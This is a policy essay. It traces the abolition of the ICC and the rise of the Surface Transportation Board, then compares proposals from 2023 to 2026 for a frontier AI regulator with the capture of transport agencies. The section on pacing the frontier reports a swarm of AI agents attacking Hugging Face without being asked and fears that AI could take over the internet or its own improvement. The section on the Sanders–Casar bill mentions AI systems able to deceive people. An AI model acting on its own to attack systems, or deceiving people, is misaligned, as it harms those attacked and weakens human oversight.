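The 1980 laws on trucking and railroads did not set a date for closing the ICC, so its defenders could keep it open just by blocking any bill in Congress to abolish it. They included many carriers and shippers, and the lawyers who practised before the Commission.

President Reagan wanted smaller government, but in 1981 he made Reese Taylor, a supporter of regulation, the ICC's chairman. Stone and Landry describe the appointment as a reward to the Teamsters, who had backed Reagan's campaign. Taylor fired the deregulators on his staff. But Reagan's other appointees favoured deregulation and often outvoted him, and the commissioners came to dislike each other so much that they did business by memo. In 1982 Congress passed a law that reduced the number of commissioners and prevented Taylor's reappointment.

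The Commission kept giving up powers over its chairman's objections. In 1983 it freed almost all boxcar traffic from regulation, with Taylor dissenting. A federal appeals court then ruled that part of the decision went too far, so the ICC had to keep some authority it had tried to give up. Its staff fell from 2,113 in 1976 to 699 by the end of the 1980s.

Bills to close the ICC came up repeatedly from 1983. Heather Gradison, a later chairman, supported abolition as long as another agency took over the remaining rail functions. In 1993 an attempt to abolish it failed in the House by only 15 votes, after two commissioners admitted they were doing nothing to earn their salaries.

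### The 1994 trucking laws

Much of the ICC's remaining work on trucking was receiving price lists. Truckers still had to file their rates and charge exactly what they had filed, but after 1980 many of them negotiated lower rates with customers without filing them. If a trucker with a filed rate of $1,000 hauled a load for $800 and later went bankrupt, the trustee collecting money for its creditors could sue the customer for the other $200. The ICC tried to protect customers from these claims, but in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not excuse them from paying the filed rate. Congress made the claims easier to settle in 1993.

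A rule that the ICC had once used to keep prices high now mostly exposed shippers to legal risk. In 1994 GAO reported that the ICC spent half its time on formalities, and the House voted to abolish it. The Senate preferred a compromise, which became the Trucking Industry Regulatory Reform Act of August 1994. The act ended the filing of most trucking rates, which would cut the ICC's budget by about a third, and removed the "public convenience and necessity" test for new truckers. Applicants had to show only that they were safe, insured and willing to follow the rules.

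Around 40 states still regulated trucking within their borders. Federal Express had won a court ruling in 1991 that California could not control its rates, because federal law barred states from regulating airlines. United Parcel Service, which relied more on trucks, lobbied for the same freedom because state controls now favoured Federal Express, its main competitor. A second law of August 1994 barred states from regulating truckers' prices, routes or services from the start of 1995, but let them keep their authority over safety and insurance.

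### The ICC Termination Act

Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, and President Clinton, a Democrat, also proposed closing the ICC. The expected savings were small. Moore's article *Clearing the Track*, which urged Congress to abolish the agency and repeal its governing law, cited a GAO estimate that doing both would save $39 million a year.

By 1995 the argument was mostly about who should get the ICC's railroad work. The Clinton administration wanted the Justice Department to decide on mergers. The railroads wanted the Department of Transportation to take over all of the ICC's powers. The National Industrial Transportation League, which represented large shippers, suggested a new agency inside that department, and Congress eventually chose something close to that. Clinton signed the ICC Termination Act on 29 December 1995.

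The Surface Transportation Board opened on 2 January 1996 with the ICC's last three commissioners as its members. It kept the ICC's building and telephone numbers. Almost half of the ICC's employees went to the Federal Highway Administration instead, to work on trucking. At a reception that month, Gus Owen, one of the three members, told a historian that "Congress needed a trophy" and that the closure was only a perception.

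Politicians' desire for a symbolic victory helps explain the vote to abolish the ICC but not its timing, since they had wanted to close agencies for years. By 1995 the ICC had few defenders. Truckers' certificates had been worthless for over a decade, and the 1994 law had removed most of the staff's paperwork. The remaining supporters cared mainly about railroads, and Congress could satisfy many of them with a smaller board.

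### Who does the work now

| Function | Former agency | Present home | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing airlines | CAB | Department of Transportation | Applicants must be fit and under US control; no test of need |
| International air routes | CAB | Department of Transportation | Chooses airlines where a treaty limits flights |
| Antitrust immunity for airline alliances | CAB | Department of Transportation | Can let US and foreign airlines set fares together |
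| Air passengers' rights | CAB | Department of Transportation | Rules on refunds, overbooking and deceptive practices |
| Small-city flights | CAB | Department of Transportation | Direct subsidies to airlines |
| Domestic airline mergers | CAB | Justice Department | Ordinary antitrust review |
| Rail rates, mergers and abandonments | ICC | Surface Transportation Board | Rate limits for captive shippers; approval of mergers and line closures |
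| Truck registration | ICC | Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | Safety and insurance requirements |
| Household movers | ICC | Mainly the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | Rules on estimates, delivery and complaints |

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which Congress created in 1999, took over the trucking work from the highway agency. Registering a trucking firm is now very different from what Bee Line Express went through to serve Albertville, because an established carrier cannot keep a newcomer out by showing that there are already enough trucks.

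Household movers have stricter rules because most customers move rarely and cannot easily judge a firm in advance. A dishonest mover can also load a family's furniture and then demand more money before delivering it. If a mover gives a non-binding estimate of $2,000, it must hand over the goods when the customer pays $2,200, and bill any remaining charges later. This rule protects customers without limiting the number of movers.

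The airline fitness test leaves the department more discretion. In the early 1990s it refused to license a new airline planned by Frank Lorenzo, the former head of Eastern Airlines, citing serious safety and compliance problems at airlines he had run. A federal appeals court upheld the decision. Moore blames pressure from airline unions and argues that proof of insurance should be enough. The unions did want that result, but a regulator concerned only with safety could have reached it too. Moore has a better complaint about another case, in which the Secretary of Transportation pressed Northwest Airlines to drop plans for cheap flights in competition with the much smaller Reno Air. The Secretary may have been trying to stop Northwest from driving out a competitor, but the CAB had often given similar reasons for rejecting low fares.

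The Department of Transportation still sometimes awards routes much as the CAB did. In 2019 it divided twelve new daily flights to Tokyo's Haneda airport among four US airlines. An agreement with Japan limited the number of flights, so someone had to decide which airlines got them. Many other treaties, known as open-skies agreements, let airlines decide how often to fly.

Alliance immunity is more like the old system. Since 1993, when Northwest and the Dutch airline KLM received it, the department has let groups of airlines set international fares and schedules jointly. This can help passengers who change from one partner to another, because two separate airlines would each add a markup to their part of the trip. On a nonstop route that both partners fly, immunity removes a competitor. The department can exclude such routes, but it must still judge whether the benefits to some travellers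 outweigh the harm to others.

Subsidies for small-city flights were supposed to last ten years, but Congress later made them permanent. Airlines bid to provide the service, and the government pays them directly. The subsidy may be wasteful, as Moore thinks, but unlike the hidden taxes Posner described, it appears in the federal budget and does not require keeping airlines off other routes.

Trucking rate bureaus survived the ICC by twelve years. The 1995 Act let the new Board approve agreements among truckers to set rates together, and approval still protected them from antitrust law. Most shippers negotiated discounts from these joint rates, so mainly customers with little bargaining power paid the full rate. The Board withdrew its approval in 2007, and the exemption ended on 1 January 2008, nearly sixty years after Congress created it.

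### What the new Board does for captive shippers

The Surface Transportation Board can limit a railroad's rate only if the shipper has no effective alternative and the rate is at least 180 percent of the variable cost of carrying the freight. If hauling a ton of coal adds $10 to the railroad's costs, a power station with no effective alternative can challenge a rate of $25 but not one of $17, and the Board cannot reduce the $25 rate below $18.

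In the largest cases, the shipper designs an imaginary railroad that would carry its freight, along with other traffic on the same route, as efficiently as possible, and calculates what that railroad would need to charge. If the real rate is higher, the Board can order a cut. The method addresses the problem in the Ingot Molds case from the customer's side, since it lets railroads charge enough to pay for track but not for inefficiency or track the shipper doesn't need. Building the model can cost millions of dollars, so many shippers with smaller claims cannot use it.

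Moore thought captive shippers needed no protection. He argued that a railroad that overcharges a coal mine will lose the traffic, because the mine has to sell at the market price. If the mine has unusually low costs, the railroad may take some of its profit, but that only moves money from one group of shareholders to another. This is a fair description of an existing mine, but an investor might not open a new one if the only railroad nearby could later take most of the return. A power station may also pass a high freight rate on to households that have no other supplier.

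Railroads must still get the Board's permission to abandon a line, although the Board approves most requests and can exempt little-used lines from a full review. Its power over mergers matters more, because antitrust law no longer applies to a merger once the Board approves it.

### Did the agencies survive under new names?

The railroad part of the ICC largely survived as the Surface Transportation Board, which kept the ICC's members and telephone numbers. The Board has since moved closer to the ICC's original form. A 2015 law separated it from the Department of Transportation and increased its membership from three to five, the number Congress had chosen for the ICC in 1887.

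However, the powers that had made both agencies useful to a cartel were gone. No federal agency can now refuse a new domestic airline or trucking firm because it thinks the existing ones are enough, and none sets minimum fares or freight rates to protect one carrier from another. Hundreds of carriers entered markets that the old agencies had closed, which is evidence that the CAB's closure was more than a change of name.

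The more favourable reading is that only functions with a defensible purpose survived. Insurance requirements for truckers and protection for captive shippers fit this reading, but the rate bureaus fit it badly. Truckers kept their antitrust exemption for years after economists had made a strong case against it, and Congress left it to the Board to end the exemption. Alliance immunity has a defensible purpose on some routes, but airlines also have an interest in keeping it where it reduces competition.

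Rail mergers are the hardest case to classify. The railroads kept merger review away from the Justice Department in 1995 and benefited the next year, when the Board approved Union Pacific's purchase of the Southern Pacific over the department's opposition. Severe congestion followed on the combined network in 1997 and 1998. The Board suspended major mergers in 2000 and the next year adopted a tougher standard, which requires large railroads to show that a merger would enhance competition. Several big railroads had also wanted the pause, because two of their competitors were planning to merge, so these actions are not clear evidence that the Board was independent of the industry. Congress probably kept each function for a mixture of reasons, and a good public reason for keeping one was not necessarily the decisive reason.

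### The Union Pacific–Norfolk Southern merger

In July 2025 Union Pacific, which operates in the western United States, agreed to buy Norfolk Southern, which operates in the East. The $85 billion deal would create the first coast-to-coast freight railroad under one owner and leave five major railroads, according to *Trump fires Democratic Surface Transportation Board member before huge rail merger decision* (Funk, Associated Press, 2025).

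The chief executives of Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern said at a November conference that a simpler network would win freight from trucks (Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern, 2026). The claim has some merit, because freight crossing the country now usually has to change railroads, which takes time and makes it harder to know who is responsible for a delay. But a factory on Norfolk Southern's track may now be able to choose between Union Pacific and its rival BNSF for the western part of a trip, and a merged company would have reason to favour its own line. Baratta (2026) reports in *Regulators Finally Poised to Review America’s Biggest Rail Merger* that workers, shippers and rival railroads oppose the deal.

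The Board rejected the first application as incomplete in January 2026. On 18 August it adopted a schedule for reviewing a revised version, and in September it unanimously refused opponents' requests to dismiss the case without a full review, according to Union Pacific (2026). That vote lets the review continue but does not mean the members will approve the merger. The companies were still arguing for it on 23 November, and the Board had not announced a decision by early December.

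On 27 August 2025, before the review began, President Trump fired Robert Primus, one of the Board's two Democrats, which turned a two-to-two split between the parties into a Republican majority. Primus had been the only member to vote against the last big rail merger, in 2023, but had not taken a position on this one. The White House said he "did not align with the President's America First agenda". Senator Tammy Baldwin accused Trump of stacking the Board in favour of the merger, and a rail union blamed the firing on hedge funds and the largest railroads.

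By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Primus's firing is not yet evidence of capture. The timing suited the railroads, but Trump had also fired members of agencies that had nothing to do with the merger, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Proof that the railroads had asked for Primus's removal would strengthen the charge. In August 2026 Progressive Railroading's *STB* reported that Karen Hedlund, the remaining Democrat, had gained a second term, which would be surprising if Trump were simply removing Democrats.

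### Presidents can now fire commissioners

Primus sued because the law allowed a president to remove a Board member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress had given ICC commissioners the same protection in 1887. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to fire the officials who use it. The Court counted making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in federal court as executive work. The ruling directly covered only the Federal Trade Commission, and the Court treated the Federal Reserve as a separate question. But the Congressional Research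 Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably fire members of dozens of similar agencies at will.

Primus's lawyers evidently thought this included the Surface Transportation Board, which makes rules for railroads and decides cases against them. They dropped the claim that the firing had broken the removal law but kept the claim that Trump had fired Primus, the Board's only Black member, partly because of race. The court record published with Pollard and Kaplan's *Primus v. Trump* (2025) shows that Judge Dabney Friedrich granted the government's motion to dismiss on 5 November 2026.

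The dissenting justices objected that the ruling upset more than a century of practice dating to the ICC. The majority answered that officials whom a president cannot remove often become more dependent on Congress. Huntington's account gives that answer some support, since the railroads' allies in the Senate protected the ICC in 1950 from a president who wanted to reorganise it. Removal at will would have let Ford or Carter replace a protectionist commission at once instead of waiting for vacancies.

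A president can use the same power to help an industry. When Reagan put Taylor in charge of the ICC, the other commissioners could outvote him without risking their jobs. Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority before a board acts. According to the Congressional Research Service, such rules could limit a president's control but could also slow an agency or stop it from acting.

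## Proposals for a frontier AI regulator and the charge of capture, 2023–2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety rules. Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at leading AI companies, set out a fuller plan in *Frontier AI Regulation*, with safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a regulator to enforce the standards, possibly through licences.

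These licences would have depended on safety. The CAB could turn away a competent airline because it thought existing service was enough, and neither plan gave a regulator that power over AI companies. But an expensive safety licence can also keep firms out, so it matters who sets the test and who pays for it. Later proposals differ widely on both points.

### A standards body paid for by the industry

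In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is an industry-funded self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, so the new body would test his own company's models.

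It would choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model that scored above its thresholds as a frontier model. At first, companies would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The requirement would cover foreign and open-source models too.

The board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because testing needs a lot of computing power and staff whom AI companies also want to hire. Hassabis does not propose price controls.

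This approach to entry resembles the safety certificate in the 1938 Civil Aeronautics Act, which every qualified airline could get. But the established companies would have some influence over the test, because Hassabis would have the body consult them on its first evaluations and develop its own secret ones later. He wants the tests to check, among other things, whether a model produces reasoning that people can read. Readable reasoning would help inspectors look for deception, but testing for it could shut out a newcomer whose models reason safely in some other way.

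The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier companies. The closest parallel in the CAB's record is the joint cut in flights it approved in 1971.

Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which describes that report, accepts FINRA as a reasonable model but finds much of the design unsettled. It compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to address this problem by having more public governors than industry ones, but the public governors' interests can change over time.

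The Council's experts would therefore fund the writing of safety standards entirely with money from outside the industry, while AI companies would fund the shared testing equipment. This split seems a better safeguard than board seats alone, because whoever writes the standard decides what the tests measure.

Another problem is that AI companies now decide, one release at a time, what outside evaluators may examine. Airlines had to file their fares with the CAB, so the Board at least knew what it was regulating. An AI regulator without guaranteed access to models would depend on the companies for its evidence. Some of its findings could also be military secrets, which would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether it was treating competitors fairly.

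### A commission or a department

Cass Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, prefers a government agency, probably with five members. Sunstein is a law professor who, under President Obama, ran the White House office that reviews regulations. His commission could investigate companies, require reports, make rules, impose fines, and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts could review its rules, which would generally have to take account of costs and benefits.

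Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license companies and whether the law should make them pay for it. Without licensing, the commission could punish a company for a dangerous release, but a newcomer would not need its permission to start. Licensing would give the commission a form of control over entry, and established companies would then have a reason to care how strictly it treated applicants.

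He would like the members to be independent, but the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on commissions makes that unlikely. As a substitute, he suggests the President could publicly promise not to fire them without cause, though nobody could enforce the promise.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much stricter bill on 23 September. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a board of scientific and technical advisers. Companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Development of advanced AI would stop until the department had written its safety rules.

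The bill would also ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. The ban would extend to systems that show warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people or change their own functions.

Established companies would gain little from the pause, since it would keep the leaders from pulling further ahead. The approval process might benefit them more in the long run if the regulator came to trust the companies it knew best, as Carpenter suggested happens in drug approval.

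### Duties borrowed from utilities and railroads

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, addresses a different danger, that a few firms will control the chips, computing power and models everyone else needs. Its proposed remedies include separating some of these businesses, requiring firms to serve customers without discrimination, much as common carriers had to, and public provision of AI resources.

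Suppose a company sells access to its model and also sells a legal-research program built on it. A non-discrimination rule would require the company to let a rival program use the model on the same terms. The rule restrains the established company and may help newcomers, which is the opposite of what entry control does. A regulator could still apply it too broadly, as the CAB did with discount fares.

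Economists usually cite the CAB as a warning, but Sitaraman, who has also proposed rules for AI, admires its record and has defended controlled competition among airlines. His AI proposals do not depend on that view, because Congress could require AI companies to serve everyone without limiting the number of companies.

### Licensing without a licensing law

While others were designing regulators, the Trump administration began to influence when companies could release their best models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased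 model was covered.

The order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal analysis site, argued that the order could not lawfully have required licensing, because it cited no statute that allowed this and Congress had not passed a new one.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, which ended public access to both. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. According to the Cato Institute (2026), the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and did not provide a report of an expert-led evaluation. Both models became available again on 1 July.

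On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

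By mid-July officials were also choosing which organisations could use new frontier models, according to a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Adam Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

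Conner had already called the arrangement "de facto licensing" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Groups with very different politics reached the same conclusion. The libertarian Cato Institute called the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the events of June had confirmed an earlier warning that the order would create an involuntary system.

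Conner concedes that OpenAI may have been willing to limit its launch anyway, but points out that the company had just seen the same government take Anthropic's product off the market. An official's request is harder to refuse two weeks after such an action.

An airline applying to the CAB had more protection than an AI company has under this system. The airline knew the legal test, however vague, was entitled to a public hearing, and could go to court. An AI company that agrees to an informal request may have no order to challenge in court.

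Conner is mainly worried about abuse by the President. Officials could, for example, block the release of one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a competitor in which the President's family had invested. Such favouritism would count as capture only if the favoured company had helped bring it about. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any such restriction.

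*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, raises the more familiar objection that a licensing regime can become "a competitive moat that protects incumbents". AEI would instead let industry standards develop through experience.

The table compares the main designs with the CAB.

| Design | Who decides on entry | Control of prices | Who pays | Who runs it | What established companies may do |
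|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAB before 1978 | The Board, after asking whether the public needs the service | Yes | Taxpayers | Five presidential appointees | Protest applications; agree fares jointly with approval |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, through safety tests that are voluntary at first | None proposed | Mostly AI companies | A board that includes independent experts | Advise on the first tests; join a coordinated slowdown |
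| Sunstein's commission | Left open | None proposed | Perhaps AI companies | Probably five members | Challenge rules and fines in court |
| Sanders–Casar department | The department, under its safety rules | None announced | Presumably taxpayers | A federal department with technical advisers | Submit plans and seek approval |
| Informal system of 2026 | Federal officials, under an unpublished framework | None known | Presumably taxpayers | The White House and federal agencies | Negotiate releases privately |

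### The dispute over "pacing the frontier"

In mid-September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and this process could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

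The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

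The charge of forming a cartel concerns the second step. Competitors that agree to limit how fast they improve their products may violate antitrust law, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. He also acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for supporting regulation.

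David Sacks, the venture capitalist Trump chose as his AI adviser after the 2024 election, questioned why companies needed the government's permission to slow down at all, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column in the conservative Patriot Post, carried a blunter version of the objection: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

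Any one company can slow down without permission, but it may lose customers and investors to competitors that do not, just as an airline that cut its flights under the CAB lost passengers. Amodei's case for coordination depends on this risk being real. But the airlines could have made the same argument for their joint cuts in 1971, which left travellers worse off.

Some critics on the other side of politics were equally suspicious of the companies. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and suggested their own structure for safety talks. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulations.

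In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to the plan. Their support alone does not show whether they shared Amodei's fears or whether a joint slowdown would suit them commercially.

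Karpf has a more specific objection to the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's call for governments to make other companies accept evaluators answers only part of this objection, because a company could let evaluators in, as the law required, and still ignore what they found.

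On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what he calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. As signed, it lets the companies supervise themselves without an independent regulator.

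### Proposals in Congress

By the autumn of 2026 Congress had several competing proposals before it. Conner described two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of the problems of frontier AI. The Sanders–Casar bill had no number yet when its sponsors unveiled it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously, but its head wanted "a more measured approach".

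Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed a separate framework for frontier AI. Londono (2026) responded for the Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, arguing that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state rules. The 1994 trucking law also overrode state rules, but left states their authority over safety, the main subject of the AI proposals. A single federal AI law would save companies from following many sets of rules, but would also leave them only one regulator to influence.

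Congress had not created a frontier AI regulator by November 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and some means of pacing the frontier as a whole. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. If Congress set the speed limits, companies would not need an antitrust exemption to agree on them, but they would have a strong reason to lobby over how strict the limits were and which competitors had to obey them.

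## What the transport record predicts for a frontier AI regulator

Five conditions helped the CAB and the ICC protect established carriers:

- The agency controlled both entry and prices.
- Established carriers could protest when a newcomer applied.
- Congress grandfathered carriers that were already in business.
- The law made the agency responsible for the industry's health as well as its conduct.
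- Each passenger or shipper lost fairly little from the controls, while carriers and unions had a lot to defend.

Whether an AI regulator would meet these conditions depends on its design, and most proposals resemble one of three types. A licensing agency would approve or reject frontier models, or the companies behind them, before release. A standards body funded by AI companies would do similar work. A disclosure law would require companies to report their risks and admit auditors, but would not give anyone the power to decide who may enter the market.

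| Condition | Licensing agency | Industry-funded standards body | Disclosure and audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of entry and prices | Entry only | Entry only, once its tests become compulsory | Neither |
| Right to protest | Likely if the agency holds hearings | Members have less need of it if they help write the tests | No applications to protest |
| Grandfathering | Likely for companies already licensed or operating | Likely if the tests copy members' current practice | Little to grandfather |
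| Duty to promote the industry | Only if Congress adds one | No formal duty, but the body depends on the industry's money | Only if Congress adds one |
| Scattered payers, organised beneficiaries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How closely an AI regulator would match

None of the main proposals would set AI prices, so licensed companies could still undercut one another. An AI licence would therefore protect its owner less than a trucking certificate did. A limit on the speed of AI progress could provide some of the missing protection. AI companies compete largely by releasing more capable models, and a common limit would restrain that competition much as fixed fares restrained price competition among airlines. The companies might not gain much, because they could compete in other ways, as the airlines did by adding flights.

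Congress could easily leave a right to protest out of a safety licence. But an established company could still present a commercial objection as a safety concern, for example by warning that a competitor's downloadable model is too dangerous to release. The warning might also be correct, because people who can download a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply (Ball 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*).

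Grandfathering a company would be worth much more than grandfathering a model, since better models soon replace each one. Ball wants governments to regulate frontier companies rather than individual models, because models change almost weekly and thresholds based on training computation missed the first reasoning models. This makes technical sense, but a company-wide licence would be more like an airline's certificate.

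Congress could recreate the CAB's duty to promote the industry it regulated by telling an AI agency to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones. The agency might then see a delayed model release as its own failure, as the CAB could see an airline's losses.

The people a future AI accident might harm are even harder to organise than airline passengers, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. Some of AI's opponents, however, are well organised. Ball expects lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies to lobby a central regulator for rules that protect their work, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review AI output. The railroads similarly campaigned for the ICC to regulate trucks.

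### Predictions for the three designs

A licensing agency would probably come to favour companies it already knew, without closing the market as completely as the CAB did. Newcomers would wait longer for approval than established companies with equally safe models, and companies that had opposed licensing would start to defend it. This favouritism would be much stronger if the agency could consider whether the market needed another developer, or had to divide a fixed allowance of AI progress among applicants.

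An industry-funded standards body would probably adopt tests that its members' models could already pass. Most models that failed would come from newcomers and companies with unusual methods. This could reduce competition without making the public much safer.

A disclosure law would leave the market open to new companies. But companies would probably file reports that reveal little, and auditors who wanted repeat business would be unlikely to press them for more. The paperwork would also burden small developers more than large ones. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests matching requirements to a model's capability and providing free compliance tools, which would reduce that burden without exempting the most capable models.

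### Cheaper is not necessarily better

Low fares within California were good evidence against the CAB because it was supposed to serve the people who bought tickets. AI safety rules mainly protect people who are not customers. In one of Ball's examples, AI agents commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The criminal who uses them gets what he wants, and the victims never chose the product. A cheap unlicensed model is therefore not enough to show that a licensing system has failed.

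Abolishing an AI regulator would also carry more risk than abolishing the CAB did. When Congress closed the CAB, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was already inspecting aircraft. If only one agency tested frontier models, closing it could leave nobody doing that work.

Safety rules can also backfire when no company has influenced them. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models the choices of companies that build general AI models and companies that adapt them for particular uses. If the law sets a badly designed minimum for safety spending, the builder may spend less and rely on the adapter's legal duty, so overall safety falls. In the same model, better rules raise safety and leave both companies better off. The result is theoretical and doesn't show how often the problem would occur, but it means a drop in safety is not by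 itself evidence of capture.

### Weak rules or closed markets

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. Most experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, and in two of those the expert doubted that it was happening.

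The experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 interviews. For example, companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, or published voluntary safety policies that became the starting point for legislation. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, industry influence on academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

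The interviews are better evidence about how companies resist new rules than about how they would use existing ones, because no rules for general-purpose AI were in force at the time. Similar interviews about railroads in 1892 might have found executives who wanted to abolish the ICC rather than executives who relied on it. Wei and colleagues also chose the experts for their knowledge rather than at random, did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and warned against treating the results as a forecast.

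Companies weakened a proposed AI rule in California. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), an early version of the state's frontier AI bill, SB 1047, covered efficient models that performed as well as the largest ones. Legislators removed that clause after technology firms and trade associations objected. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. The link between industry pressure and the clause's removal is clearer than in most claims of capture. It is less clear that the removal harmed the public, because the clause could also have covered small developers.

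The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases that fitted its patterns of capture in 100 articles about four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025. The count shows how widely journalists reported such behaviour, but not how often it changed a rule.

Companies do not seem to be overwhelming agencies with technical evidence in public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of similar length, those from businesses cited less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. But earlier studies of other rules, which Tran and colleagues review, found that businesses had disproportionate influence on the final text. Companies can also make their case in private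 meetings, which the study did not cover.

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, and fears protective rules more than weak ones. The article examines the harms that captured safety rules could cause and criticises several proposed remedies. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory. Baptists sincerely supported bans on selling alcohol, and these bans also helped bootleggers by removing their legal competitors.

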